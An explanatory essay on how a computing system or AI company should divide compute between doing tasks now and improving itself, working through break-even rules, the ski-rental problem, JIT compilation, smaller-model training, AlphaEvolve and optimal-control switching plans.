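# Dividing Compute Between Doing Tasks and Improving the System

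## The choice between output now and a better system later

A computing system can use its processing time to do the tasks people want done today or to get better at later ones. Improvement is worthwhile only if the better system then runs long enough to make up for the work left undone in the meantime. Factory owners face the same problem when they halt a production line to refit it, and economists treat it as a choice between consumption and investment. The choice is more complicated in computing because the same machines can do both the tasks and the improving, and a better system may be better at both.

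### Who has to choose

The smallest decision-maker is a single program with limited processing time. A program that plays a video game can use its next fraction of a second to pick a move, to plan several moves ahead, or to learn from the moves it has already made. Its designers usually decide this in advance. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) gives an example from Atari games, where designers commonly let a program see only every fifth frame, which makes it run five times faster and barely lowers its score. The paper's experiment let the program decide for itself by adding actions that do nothing in the game but change how much the program computes. Training penalized compute alongside the game's own reward. The trained programs used compute about three times as efficiently on average. They learned only how often to make a decision, which is one part of the larger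 choice, but the result shows that a program can learn to ration its own processing.

An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. The choice matters more when an agent can edit its own code. It does nothing else during a round spent rewriting itself, but an early rewrite has more rounds left in which to be useful. *Hyperagents* (2026) reports a self-modifying agent that added a rule about this to its own program. The rule changed the agent's instructions according to how many rounds remained, on the reasoning that early changes compound while late ones should be cautious.

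A company that trains AI models and sells access to them must divide the chips in its data centres between answering customers' questions and running researchers' training runs. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), it often has to buy capacity before it knows how much customers will want. In March 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an image generator that drew more users than its machines could serve. The company moved compute from research to meet the demand, and its president, Greg Brockman, later described this as "sacrificing the future for the present" in a video covered by Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. In Kim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said the most intense conversations inside the company were about how to divide compute. OpenAI's rival Anthropic, according to Axios, schedules training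 around the times of peak demand, when taking a machine off customer work would leave the most work undone.

### Terms, and a cluster of 100 machines

Compute is processing capacity used over time, and can be measured in machine-hours, arithmetic operations or dollars. Task compute produces output somebody wants now, such as answers for customers. Improvement compute is used to make the system better at later tasks, and includes compute used on attempts that fail. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) makes much the same distinction between an agent's deployment budget and its improvement budget, and counts both searching for a change and checking that it works as part of the improvement budget.

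Three quantities then describe the system at any moment. The compute stock, *C*, is all the compute available. Efficiency, *A*, is the useful output from one unit of task compute. The improvement share, *s*, is the fraction of the compute stock that goes to improvement. As long as no machine serves both purposes at once,

output per day = *A* × (1 − *s*) × *C*.

If a cluster has 100 identical machines that each finish one task a day, it finishes 100 tasks a day when all of them work on tasks. In that case *A*, the number of tasks each working machine finishes per day, is 1, and *s*, the share of machines working on the system's design, is 0. The operator can move machines from tasks to design, where they test other versions of the software on old tasks and keep what works better. With ten machines on design, *s* is 0.1 and daily output falls to 90. The design work can increase output only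 by raising *A* on later days.

In an AI company, doing tasks corresponds roughly to inference, and improving the system to training and experiments. A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. The model first learns to predict text from a very large collection, then goes through further stages that reward it for following instructions or solving problems. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that these later stages have begun to need as much compute as the first, and even more. After training, the parameters are usually frozen. Inference is running the finished model to produce output, such as an answer to a customer's question. Experiments are trial runs, mostly much smaller than a full training run, that researchers use to find out which designs or data are worth using at full scale. Epoch AI, a research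 group that studies company accounts, similarly separates compute for research and development from compute for inference.

The purpose of a computation decides its category, so inference can be improvement compute and training can be task compute. When a company's engineers have a model write code for the next training run, that inference is improvement compute. Training is task compute when a customer pays for a model that will do one job and then be thrown away.

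### One-off, repeated and compounding improvement

Suppose that finding a better design for the cluster takes 300 machine-days, or 30 days for ten machines, and that the design lets each machine finish an extra tenth of a task a day. Whether the search is worthwhile depends largely on what happens after the design is found.

The operator may stop there and put the ten machines back on tasks. This is a one-off improvement, in which efficiency rises from 1 to 1.1 and stays there. Or the ten machines may keep working on the design and find another improvement of the same size every 30 days, using 300 machine-days each time. Efficiency then rises in a straight line. In the third case, compounding improvement, the new design speeds up design work as much as it speeds up tasks, so each gain reduces the machine time needed for the next. The second improvement then takes about 273 machine-days and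 the third takes 250.

| Tasks finished on | No improvement | One-off | Repeated | Compounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Day 31 | 100 | 110 | 99 | 99 |
| Day 301 | 100 | 110 | 180 | 234 |
| Day 601 | 100 | 110 | 270 | 630 |

The figures optimistically assume that good ideas never become harder to find. One could easily mistake the repeated and compounding cases for each other, because they are identical on day 31 and differ only modestly even after 300 days. By day 601 they differ by more than a factor of two.

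The American engineer Douglas Engelbart offered a vocabulary for these differences in *Toward High-Performance Organizations* (1992), which divides an organisation's activities into three levels, A, B and C (letters unrelated to the symbols for efficiency and compute stock). A is the organisation's ordinary work, B improves how people do that work, and C improves how they do B. In the cluster, finishing tasks is A. Writing software that finishes them faster is B. Building a test bench that judges a new design in one day instead of three is C, because it does nothing for today's tasks but makes every later search for a better design faster.

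Engelbart described the effect as a curve of capability over time. Raising the capability for ordinary work gives a "one-shot boost". Raising the capability to improve makes the curve steeper from then on, and raising the capability of the C activity increases the rate at which the curve steepens. The paper calls the last two "single and double compounding", which is a little loose, because a single better test bench makes the cluster's capability grow faster but still in a straight line. For the curve to keep bending upwards, the capacity to improve must keep rising.

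Engelbart thought that could happen through feedback, in which an organisation uses the products of its improvement work to do further improvement work. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, he noticed in the first years of the research that a team building tools for thinking could use those tools to do its own research. He called this bootstrapping. It explains why the compounding cluster needs no separate machines for C work, because in that cluster a design that is better at tasks is also better at producing new designs. Not every improvement has this property. If the cluster's tasks are translations, a better dictionary speeds up the tasks but not the search for new designs.

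The Doug Engelbart Institute's *The ABCs of Organizational Improvement* describes most B activity in organisations as "once and done" and says that C activity barely registers. In his lecture *Improving Our Ability to Improve*, Engelbart (2002) made an economic case for doing more of both. He argued that an organisation recovers what it spends on B through better A work, but that the return on further B spending eventually falls, and that investing in C can raise it again. He did not measure this effect, so its size still needs to be established by evidence.

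Writers on AI agents have since arrived at nearly the same scheme. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) separates adaptation within one task from two kinds of lasting change. In the first kind, a fixed procedure called the updater uses past experience to improve the agent. In the second, which the paper calls recursive self-improvement, experience also improves the updater. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), adds a warning that applies to all claims of compounding. An unchanging update procedure may produce a series of ever better agents, so such a series does not by itself show that the ability to improve has grown.

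*Work Agents* (2026) proposes testing whether gains compound by comparing the updated improver with a frozen copy of its predecessor on challenges that neither has seen. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* adds that both must start from the same state with the same improvement budget. For the cluster, the operator would give the old and new designs 300 machine-days each and see which finds the larger next improvement. If they do equally well, the gains are repeating rather than compounding, even if past gains were impressive.

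A company can have compounding improvement even if none of its models changes its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, points out that the improvement loop can run through researchers, AI agents, automated tests and data centres together, provided that each cycle's output adds to the capacity for the next.

### Cases that strain the definitions

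A language model can improve its answer to a hard question by writing out pages of intermediate reasoning first, or by drafting several answers and choosing among them. The extra compute this uses is task compute, because the model itself is unchanged when the next question arrives. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that researchers use "self-improving" both for a model that corrects its own draft and for an agent that rewrites its own codebase, although the two are categorically different. Liu and colleagues note that even keeping the corrected draft does not count as self-improvement unless something reusable changes with it, such as the model's parameters or the software around the model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also reserves the term for durable changes to an agent's own components. In a borderline case, engineers run a study to find out how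 long a model should think about each type of question, and make the result the default. The study is improvement compute, but the longer thinking it recommends is still task compute.

Buying machines adds to the compute stock, *C*, without raising efficiency, although customers may experience it as an improvement. If the cluster grows from 100 machines to 150, it finishes 150 tasks a day, but each machine still finishes one. Under an agreement that SpaceX disclosed in a stock-market filing, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029. This spending increases *C*. *From AGI to ASI* similarly says that running more copies of a model makes no single copy more intelligent, though a large and well-organised group might achieve what one could not. Finding a better way to organise the copies would count as a gain in efficiency. Faster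 chips can count as either compute or efficiency, as long as the unit is used consistently. If compute is measured in operations, they add to the stock; if it is measured in machine-days, they raise efficiency, because each machine-day produces more.

Some compute both does tasks and improves the system. When a customer talks to a model and the company later trains on the conversation, the same machine-hour has produced an answer and training data. The agents studied in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) are a small-scale example. After each task, they write a note to a memory that they consult in later tasks. Writing the note is improvement compute, but the note's content comes from doing the task. When the categories overlap in this way, the task share and the improvement share can add up to more than one, and the formula for daily output overstates how much output is given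 up for improvement.

### What the answer depends on

The operator of the cluster first needs to know how many tasks will go undone while machines work on improving the system. The first design gives up 300 tasks, or fewer if some of the machines would have stood idle. The operator can then compare that loss with the size of the gain. An extra tenth of a task per machine per day adds ten tasks a day across 100 machines but only one across ten, so the same discovery is worth more to a larger cluster.

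The time left to use the gain matters as much as either of the first two factors. If the cluster shuts down on day 31, the operator has given up 300 tasks and gets ten back, but if it runs for years, the loss is trivial. The last factor is whether gains build on one another, which can reverse a decision that the other three seem to settle. An improvement that yields fewer extra tasks than the operator gave up to make it may still be worth making if it reduces the compute needed for later improvements.

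## When a single improvement pays for itself

The simplest case is a one-off improvement that costs a known amount of compute and makes every later task cheaper. Let *K* be the cost of the project in machine-days, *d* the machine-days it saves on each task, and *n* the number of tasks still to come once it is finished. The total saving is *d* × *n*, so the operator should go ahead if

*d* × *n* > *K*.

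This break-even rule counts a machine-day saved next year as equal to one used today. It also leaves out any help the project gives to later projects.

### The rule on 100 machines

Each task on the cluster of 100 machines takes one machine-day. Suppose a project needs 600 machine-days and would cut the compute per task by 10%, to 0.9 machine-days. This would save 0.1 machine-days per task, so the project would save more compute than it uses if more than 6,000 tasks remain.

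If the operator puts every machine on the project, it takes 6 days and 600 tasks go undone. Afterwards the cluster finishes about 111 tasks a day (100 ÷ 0.9), about 11 more than before. Making up the 600 lost tasks takes 54 days, so the operator breaks even on day 60. The cluster finishes 6,000 tasks in those 54 days, which matches the rule.

Using fewer machines does not reduce the loss. Fifty machines need 12 days for the project, and losing 50 tasks a day for 12 days still adds up to 600 tasks. But the gain starts six days later, so the break-even point moves to day 66. In general, if a share *s* of the machines works on the project, the operator breaks even after 6/*s* + 54 days.

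| Machines on the project | Project finished | Break-even point | Tasks finished by day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10,000 |
| 100 | Day 6 | Day 60 | 10,444 |
| 50 | Day 12 | Day 66 | 10,378 |
| 10 | Day 60 | Day 114 | 9,844 |

With a horizon of 100 days, the project is worth doing with 50 or 100 machines but not with ten. By this arithmetic, an operator who does the project should use every available machine. But customers may not tolerate six days without output, and a project that takes 600 machine-days with ten machines may take more with a hundred.

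### When nobody knows how many tasks are coming

Often the operator does not know *n*, because the customer may leave next week or stay for years. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem. A skier who does not know how long the season will last can rent skis every day or buy a pair, and wants to avoid both renting for months and buying on the last day of snow.

In the cluster, the rent is the 0.1 machine-days wasted on each task under the old software, and the purchase price is the 600 machine-days of the project. A simple policy is to keep a running total of the waste and start the project when the total reaches 600, which happens after 6,000 tasks, or 60 days. This policy never costs more than twice the best choice in hindsight. To prove it, compare the operator with one who knew from the start how many tasks would come, and count only the avoidable costs, meaning waste and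 the project itself:

- If the work ends before the waste reaches *K*, the project would never have paid. The informed operator skips it too, and both pay the same.
- If the work continues, the operator pays *K* in waste and then *K* for the project, or 2*K* in all. The informed operator does the project on the first day and pays *K*.

No other fixed threshold gives a better guarantee. If an operator starts the project earlier, after waste of *w* < *K*, the work may end as soon as the project does. The total is then *w* + *K*, more than twice the *w* it would have been without the project. If the operator waits until *w* > *K*, the total may be *w* + *K*, more than twice the *K* that would have been enough. Picking the threshold at random from a suitable distribution does better on average, with an expected total of at most about 1.58 times the best possible.

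A factor of two can add little to the total compute used. In the worst case for the cluster, the work stops just after the project ends, and the operator has used 6,000 machine-days on tasks and 600 on a useless project. The informed operator would have used 6,000. The difference is only 10% because most of the compute went to tasks that had to be done anyway. The policy is useful only when the operator doesn't know how much work is coming. An operator with a signed contract for 50,000 tasks has no reason to wait 60 days.

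### A compiler that makes the choice while a program runs

A just-in-time compiler makes this decision repeatedly while a program runs. Software written in a language such as Java usually reaches the user in an intermediate form, and a virtual machine, a program for running other programs, translates it into instructions for the processor. Careful translation produces faster code than quick translation, but it uses processor time that the program itself could have used. Most programs spend most of their time in a small part of their code, so careful translation saves more time than it takes for only a few methods (named blocks of code).

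Early designers chose the switching point by trial and error. *A Survey of Adaptive Optimization in Virtual Machines* (Arnold, Fink and colleagues, 2003) quotes Hansen, who built the first such automatic system, complaining in 1974 that progress would need "a more theoretical basis". The survey also points out that Crossover, a later strategy by Plezbert and Cytron, is exactly the ski-rental policy, although its inventors did not draw the connection.

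The Jikes virtual machine, a research system from IBM, uses an explicit model to decide whether recompiling a method will save more time than it takes. *Adaptive optimization in the Jalapeño JVM* (Arnold and colleagues, 2000) presented the first version, under the system's earlier name, and reported that it improved speed both at startup and in long runs. The user guide, Jikes RVM's *Adaptive Optimization System*, describes the current procedure. The system checks at regular intervals which method is running and uses these samples to estimate how long each method has run so far. It then assumes that the program will run for as long again as it already has, and behave the same way. For each level of optimization, it adds the time needed to recompile the method to the time the method would then take in future. It picks the level with the smallest sum, or leaves the method alone if that would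 take less time. The designers measured the compiler's speed and each level's typical speedup in advance.

Suppose a method has run for 2 seconds, and recompiling it would take half a second and double its speed. Leaving it alone should take another 2 seconds, while recompiling and running the faster version should take 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 seconds, so the system recompiles. After only 0.8 seconds of running, the estimates would have been 0.8 seconds without recompiling and 0.9 with it, so the system would have left the method alone. The two options are equal at 1 second, when the slow version has taken half a second longer than the fast one would have, which is the time needed to recompile. With a single level to choose from, the Jikes assumption about the future therefore leads to the ski-rental policy.

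After recompiling, the system adjusts its records as if the method had always run at the new speed. The 2 seconds become 1, and any further optimization has to save more time than it takes, calculated from that smaller figure. Deciding whether to recompile also takes processor time. To reduce this, the first version considered only methods that passed a threshold. Its designers dropped this filter once they had reduced the overhead of the whole system about a hundredfold.

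### Training a smaller model for longer

A company that trains a language model has to decide how to divide its compute before customers start using the model. A small model can match a larger one if the company trains it on more text. This extra training is improvement compute, and each later answer then takes fewer operations because the model is smaller.

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its number of parameters and the amount of text in its training. They used the formulas to find the best model for a given training budget, and left out the cost of running it. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, put that cost back in. They measured text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, and running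 the model takes roughly two. For a given quality, the developer should therefore choose the model that minimizes

6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × tokens served.

In the paper's main example, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text instead reduces lifetime compute by 1.7 × 10²² operations, or 17%. The smaller model uses 12 billion fewer operations per token served, which saves 2.4 × 10²² over 2 trillion tokens. The extra training must therefore take about 0.7 × 10²² operations, which the developer recovers after serving roughly 600 billion tokens.

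The best model size depends heavily on expected demand. If a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens, Sardana and colleagues recommend training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28%. If the developer wants the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model and expects to serve only 100 billion tokens, the best model is only slightly smaller, at 6 billion parameters.

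The formulas came from training runs of ordinary length, so the same researchers trained 47 models with between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla recipe uses around 20. Quality was still improving at the longest runs, but more slowly than a formula fitted only to ordinary runs would predict. A developer relying on such a formula would overestimate the benefit of the extra training.

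Meta had already trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, far more than the Chinchilla laws recommend. The case for extra training is stronger for newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer, because each question uses more tokens and so fewer questions are needed to recover the compute spent on training. The weakness of this approach is that it relies on a forecast of demand. The Jikes system can monitor a method as it runs before optimizing it, but a developer who forecasts demand wrongly finds out only after training the model.

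### Reading a document before the questions arrive

The same calculation applies to a single document. A user may give a model a contract or a body of code and ask about it an hour later, and the model usually does nothing with it in the meantime. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, had models use this idle time to write down conclusions that might be useful later, then answer questions from these notes. The models' parameters did not change, but the notes were reusable, so the compute spent on them counts as improvement compute for that document.

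To test the method, Lin and colleagues split mathematics problems into the background and the final question, and showed the model the background first. With notes, models reached the same accuracy using about a fifth as many tokens when answering. That figure excludes the tokens used to write the notes. To account for these, the researchers generated more questions about each background, so that one set of notes could serve many questions. With ten questions per background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5. With fewer questions the comparison was less favourable, as the break-even rule suggests.

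This result depends on Lin and colleagues' assumption that each token produced while a user waits costs ten times as much as one produced in idle time, because fast responses cost more to provide. If the notes take 5,000 tokens to write and save 400 tokens per question, they pay for themselves on the thirteenth question at equal prices and on the second at ten to one. An operator whose machines are busy day and night has no cheap idle time and should assume prices closer to equal.

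The saving also varies from question to question. Lin and colleagues used a separate language model to estimate how predictable each question was from its background, and found that notes helped more when the question was easier to predict. Five sets of notes generally beat ten. When models could reason at length after seeing the question, they did slightly better without notes on the school-level problems, possibly because the notes contained distracting material. In a trial on software projects, where the model had to work out which files to change, notes cut the tokens needed by up to a third when the budget was small, but did worse than no notes when it was large.

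### AlphaEvolve and the cost of a search

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses compute to find better programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the procedure. The system keeps a population of programs. A language model modifies some of the better ones, and an automatic test scores the results. The cycle then repeats with the new population.

Google used AlphaEvolve to find a short formula for choosing which machine in its data centres should get each job. The choice matters because a machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job, so any idle processor capacity is wasted. The system's white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, reports that engineers tested the formula in a simulator on recent workloads that had not been used in the search, then installed it in all of Google's data centres. Later measurements showed that it recovers an average of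 0.7% of Google's computing resources. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the formula had by then been in use for over a year.

AlphaEvolve also worked on a kernel (a small, heavily used piece of code) that multiplies matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. The search used half of a set of realistic input sizes, and the engineers kept the other half to check the result. The kernel became 23% faster on average, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

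Whether such gains are worth a search depends mostly on how many machines they apply to. On the cluster of 100 machines, a gain of 0.7% frees less than one machine, so recovering the 600 machine-days spent on a project would take more than two years. In a fleet of a million machines, the same gain frees 7,000 machines, enough to recover the 600 machine-days in about two hours.

The white paper does not give the total compute used by either search, but it reports that AlphaEvolve needs thousands of candidate programs and that testing each one can feasibly take around 100 compute-hours. Testing 5,000 candidates for that long would use 500,000 compute-hours, or about 21,000 machine-days if one compute-hour is one machine-hour. The imagined fleet of a million machines would save even that much compute in three days. The search for the Gemini kernel has to use less than 1% of the compute for all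 the training that uses the kernel, which is easy if the training runs are large.

Smaller users can estimate the cost of a search from published figures. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* sets a default of 100 candidate programs per run and a maximum of 100,000. The documentation of OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same type, estimates 8 to 30 cents per candidate with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a run of 100 would cost $8 to $30 in model fees. The blogger Dmytro, in *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, made a test program 68 times faster in 15 rounds for about $3. Another 30 rounds brought the bill to $9 and barely improved the program. Users should therefore apply the break-even rule again at each stage of a search, because the average return can be good even when the last stage was not worth its cost.

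Running a project on more machines at once can also increase the total compute it needs. In the experiments of *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, as Deep Paper summarizes them, running more searches in parallel produced results sooner but took more calls to the language model overall.

Staff time is harder to account for. The white paper says that AlphaEvolve cut the kernel work from several months of engineering to days of automated experiments, while the announcement says weeks instead of months. Neither figure includes the time spent learning to use the system. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studied experts working with AlphaEvolve, found that the experts put considerable effort over many months into working out how to describe their problems so that the search would return valid solutions.

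### Counting the failed attempts

Published savings come from projects that worked. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year after the system was announced, lists many results, including a 20% reduction in excess writing to storage in one of Google's databases and a doubling of training speed for a model at the payments company Klarna. It does not list searches that found nothing. A reader who divides these gains by the cost of the successful searches alone will overestimate the return on the next search.

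If a project succeeds with probability *p*, and a failure costs as much as a success, the rule becomes

*p* × *d* × *n* > *K*.

If the cluster's project has a one-in-four chance of working, the operator needs 24,000 future tasks to justify it instead of 6,000. An operator who keeps trying similar projects until one works will, on average, make four attempts, use 2,400 machine-days, and need about 240 days to break even instead of 60. Under the ski-rental policy, the operator should likewise wait until the waste reaches *K*/*p*. All this assumes that *p* is known. If it isn't, each failure is also a reason to lower the estimate of *p* and perhaps to stop.

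AlphaEvolve improved on the best known answer in 20% of more than 50 mathematical problems and matched it in 75%, according to its white paper. Matching the record from a simple starting point is impressive, but it doesn't help somebody who already has the best known answer. If searches for better data-centre code also succeeded only one time in five, recovering the compute they used would take five times as many future tasks as the successful cases suggest. There is no good reason to expect the same rate, though, since code that few people have tried to optimize should be easier to improve than a famous mathematical record.

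A success can also save less than it appears to. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in a circuit for one of Google's AI chips, and the designers confirmed they could be removed. According to the white paper, other design software used later in the process independently found the same bits. In that case *d* is close to zero, because Google would have had most of the saving anyway.

But a failed project can use less compute than a successful one if it is stopped early. AlphaEvolve tries each candidate on small, easy tests and runs larger ones only if the first results are good. Suppose the cluster's operator had a 60-machine-day trial that reliably showed whether a project would work. Each success would then take, on average, four trials and one completed project, or 840 machine-days instead of 2,400, and the improvement would save that much compute after 8,400 tasks.

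## When improvements build on one another

The break-even rule leaves out compounding, in which an early gain also brings every later gain forward. The simplest model of this keeps the compute stock fixed and lets efficiency, *A*, start at 1 and grow at the rate *g* × *s*. Here *s* is the improvement share and *g* is the growth rate under full investment, meaning how fast efficiency grows when all compute goes to improvement. Output per year is

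(1 − *s*) × *A*,

where 1 stands for a year of output from the original system with every machine on tasks. The operator can change *s* at any moment and wants the largest total by the horizon, *T*.

In this example, *g* is 0.5 a year and *T* is 10 years. Growth is continuous, so efficiency under full investment rises by 65% a year and doubles about every 17 months.

### Why the best plan has a single switch

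Suppose *x* years remain, and the operator moves all machines from tasks to improvement for a short time Δ. The system loses *A* × Δ of output, and its efficiency rises by *g* × *A* × Δ. If it does only tasks from then on, the higher efficiency adds *g* × *A* × Δ × *x* to later output. This gain exceeds the loss if *g* × *x* > 1, so improving increases total output as long as more than 1/*g* years remain.

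We can check that no other plan does better by working backwards from the end. Let *V* be the most output that one unit of efficiency can still produce in the time left.

- At any moment, a unit of efficiency can produce output at a rate of 1 a year, or create new efficiency at a rate of *g* a year, which is worth *g* × *V*. A split earns a weighted average of the two, so it cannot beat the better one.
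- At the end *V* is zero, so tasks are better. Going back in time, *V* equals the time left until that reaches 1/*g*, where *g* × *V* = 1.
- Further back *V* is larger still, so improvement is better all the way to the start.

If *gT* is more than 1, the operator should therefore put all compute into improvement until 1/*g* before the end, and all of it into tasks after that. This gives the best total, *e*^(*gT* − 1)/*g*. If *gT* is 1 or less, the operator should put all of it into tasks from the start.

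In the example, the switch comes at the end of year 8, when efficiency has reached 54.6. Two years of tasks then yield about 109.

| Plan | Efficiency at year 10 | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| Never improve | 1 | 10 |
| Half share throughout | 12 | 22 |
| Best constant share (73%) | 39 | 28 |
| Switch after 7 years | 33 | 99 |
| Switch after 8 years | 55 | 109 |
| Switch after 9 years | 90 | 90 |

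The best plan produces nothing for the first eight years, which leaves it 8 units behind an operator who never improves the system. It then makes up that difference in less than two months. Switching a year late reduces total output by about twice as much as switching a year early.

The same rule applies to the cluster of 100 machines whose improvements compound. The first 10% gain in efficiency takes 300 machine-days of design work, or three days if the work divides evenly among all the machines, so *g* is one thirtieth per day. The operator should stop improving the system 30 days before the cluster shuts down, and should not start if the cluster has 30 days or less to run.

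Teachers of optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time, set this model as an exercise about a factory that can sell its output or reinvest it. Calogero (2020), in *Notes on Optimal Control Theory*, derives when to switch from reinvesting to selling for *g* = 1. Bourdin and Trélat (2015), in *Optimal sampled-data control, and generalizations on time scales*, limit when the factory can revise its split. Their factory runs for 12 months with *g* = 1 a month, and sells 59,874 units if it switches at month 11. It sells 44,053 if it can revise the split only every two months, and 20,014 if only every four. Reinvesting 91% of output all year, the best fixed share, yields only 5,467. But a factory that chooses its split at the start and again at months 10 and 11.5 sells 49,477 units, more than it would with six evenly spaced decisions. An operator thus needs few reviews of the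 split if one of them falls near the right moment.

Calogero also solves a variant that resembles Engelbart's distinction between improving the work and improving the ability to improve. One part of the economy always makes consumer goods. The other makes equipment, which can expand either part. With *x* years left, a unit of extra capacity for consumer goods yields *x* units of output. A unit of extra capacity for equipment yields *g* × *x*²/2, because it must first build the capacity that makes the goods. The two yields are equal when *x* = 2/*g*. With *g* = 0.5, work on the ability to improve should stop four years before the end, while ordinary improvement continues.

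### Discounting and the risk of cancellation

With a discount rate, ρ, a unit of efficiency that does tasks for the remaining *x* years is worth (1 − *e*^(−ρ*x*))/ρ instead of *x*. Setting *g* times this value equal to 1 gives the new switching point:

*x* = −ln(1 − ρ/*g*)/ρ.

In the example, a discount rate of 0.1 moves the switch from 2 years before the end to 2.2, and a rate of 0.4 moves it to 4. At a rate of 0.5 or more, improvement is never worthwhile, however long the horizon.

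A constant yearly risk of cancellation has the same effect as a higher discount rate. If the risk is *h* a year, the project survives to year *t* with probability *e*^(−*ht*), and a discount rate of *h* would multiply that year's output by the same factor. An operator who wants the largest expected output can therefore add *h* to the discount rate ρ.

Expected output does not show how likely a plan is to produce nothing. With no discounting and a cancellation risk of 0.1 a year, the best plan has an expected total of about 45, against 6.3 for never improving. But there is a 54% chance that the project ends before the switch to doing tasks, in which case it produces nothing. Many operators would reject the plan for that reason, and the discount rate does not capture this preference.

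### The endless horizon

In this model, there is no best time to switch from improving the system to doing tasks if the horizon is endless and *g* exceeds the discount rate ρ. An operator who improves for τ years and then does tasks forever gets a discounted total of *e*^((*g* − ρ)τ)/ρ. With *g* = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, the total is 10 if the operator starts tasks at once, 15 after one year and 546 after ten. Each additional year of waiting multiplies the total by about 1.5, but an operator who always waits another year never does any tasks and gets nothing.

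Splitting the machines permanently does not solve the problem. If the improvement share stays above ρ/*g*, here 20%, output grows faster than discounting shrinks it. The total is then infinite, so it cannot be used to rank a share of 30% against one of 90%. Over a very long but finite time, 90% gives a larger total than 30%, and 99% gives a larger total than 90%, which again leads towards doing no tasks.

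The argument assumes that *g* never falls. If good ideas become harder to find, the operator eventually stops putting off tasks. A unit of efficiency that does tasks forever is worth 1/ρ, so the operator should improve the system only while *g*/ρ exceeds 1, which means until *g* falls to the discount rate. If *g* started at 0.5 and halved every five years, it would fall to a discount rate of 0.1 after about 12 years.

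It also assumes that time never runs out. Any finite horizon restores a best plan, but that plan may not be sensible. With a century to go and no discounting, the operator would do no useful work for the first 98 years. A risk of cancellation can justify starting sooner, but in the example, starting at once is best only if the hazard rate exceeds 0.4 a year, or about a one-in-three chance of cancellation each year.

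*Pontryagin's Maximum Principle for Infinite Horizon Optimal Control Problems with Bounded Processes* (2020) keeps the infinite horizon but limits the discounted sum of the system's capacity over all time. Any plan that reaches this limit is then optimal, including one with a single switch, so the operator has many equally good plans.

A more practical objection is that some tasks cannot wait. Customers leave if they aren't served, and a company needs revenue to pay for its machines. Suppose the operator must always spend at least 20% of compute on tasks. With the ten-year horizon, the other 80% should still switch from improvement to tasks two years before the end, and the total falls from 109 to 61. With an endless horizon, this rule guarantees some output every year, but efficiency can still grow at 0.4 a year, so the discounted total remains infinite.

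The remaining assumption is that a unit of output is worth the same no matter how much the system already produces. Without this assumption, the puzzle can disappear.

### When the share declines gradually

The abrupt switch depends on the model's assumptions that doubling the machines working on improvement makes efficiency grow twice as fast and that doubling output doubles its value. If either relationship has diminishing returns within each period, the operator should usually divide the machines between tasks and improvement for part of the time.

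If efficiency grows at *g* × √*s*, where *s* is the share of machines working on improvement, a quarter of the machines achieves half the full growth rate. The first machines assigned to improvement are then much more productive than the last. Working backwards as before gives a best share of (*gV*/2)², up to a maximum of 1. Since *V* falls to zero at the end, so does the share. In the example, the operator keeps all the machines on improvement until 3.1 years before the end, then gradually moves them to tasks.

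Now restore the original growth rule, but let the value of output rise with its logarithm, so that each doubling is worth the same. This could describe an operator who does the most urgent tasks first. Moving a small fraction of the machines to improvement lowers the logarithm of current output by that fraction divided by the task share. It also raises the logarithm of efficiency by *g* times the fraction for each of the *x* years left. The two effects balance when

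1 − *s* = 1/(*g* × *x*).

The task share is therefore 20% with ten years left and 50% with four, and reaches 100% with two years left.

| Years left | Improvement share, original model | Diminishing returns to machines | Diminishing value of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 3 | 100% | 87% | 33% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 7% | 0% |

The logarithm also resolves the puzzle of the endless horizon. With a discount rate and no end date, the best task share is constant at ρ/*g*, or 20% in the example. Postponing all tasks would cause an unlimited loss in the present, which no later growth could make up for. The best share would change if the logarithm were replaced with another curve.

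### Turnpikes and wasps

In 1958 the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow studied this pattern by asking how an economy should get from one stock of capital goods to another by a given date. If the date is far off, the economy should first move to the mix of goods that grows fastest, stay near it for most of the time, and turn towards the desired mix only near the end. They compared this to taking a turnpike, a fast toll road that is worth a detour on a long journey but not on a short one. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (2020) traces the idea to earlier work by Frank Ramsey in 1928 and John von Neumann in 1938. Mathematicians now use the term more generally. According to *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (2025), it describes problems over a long period whose best solutions spend most of that period near a steady state.

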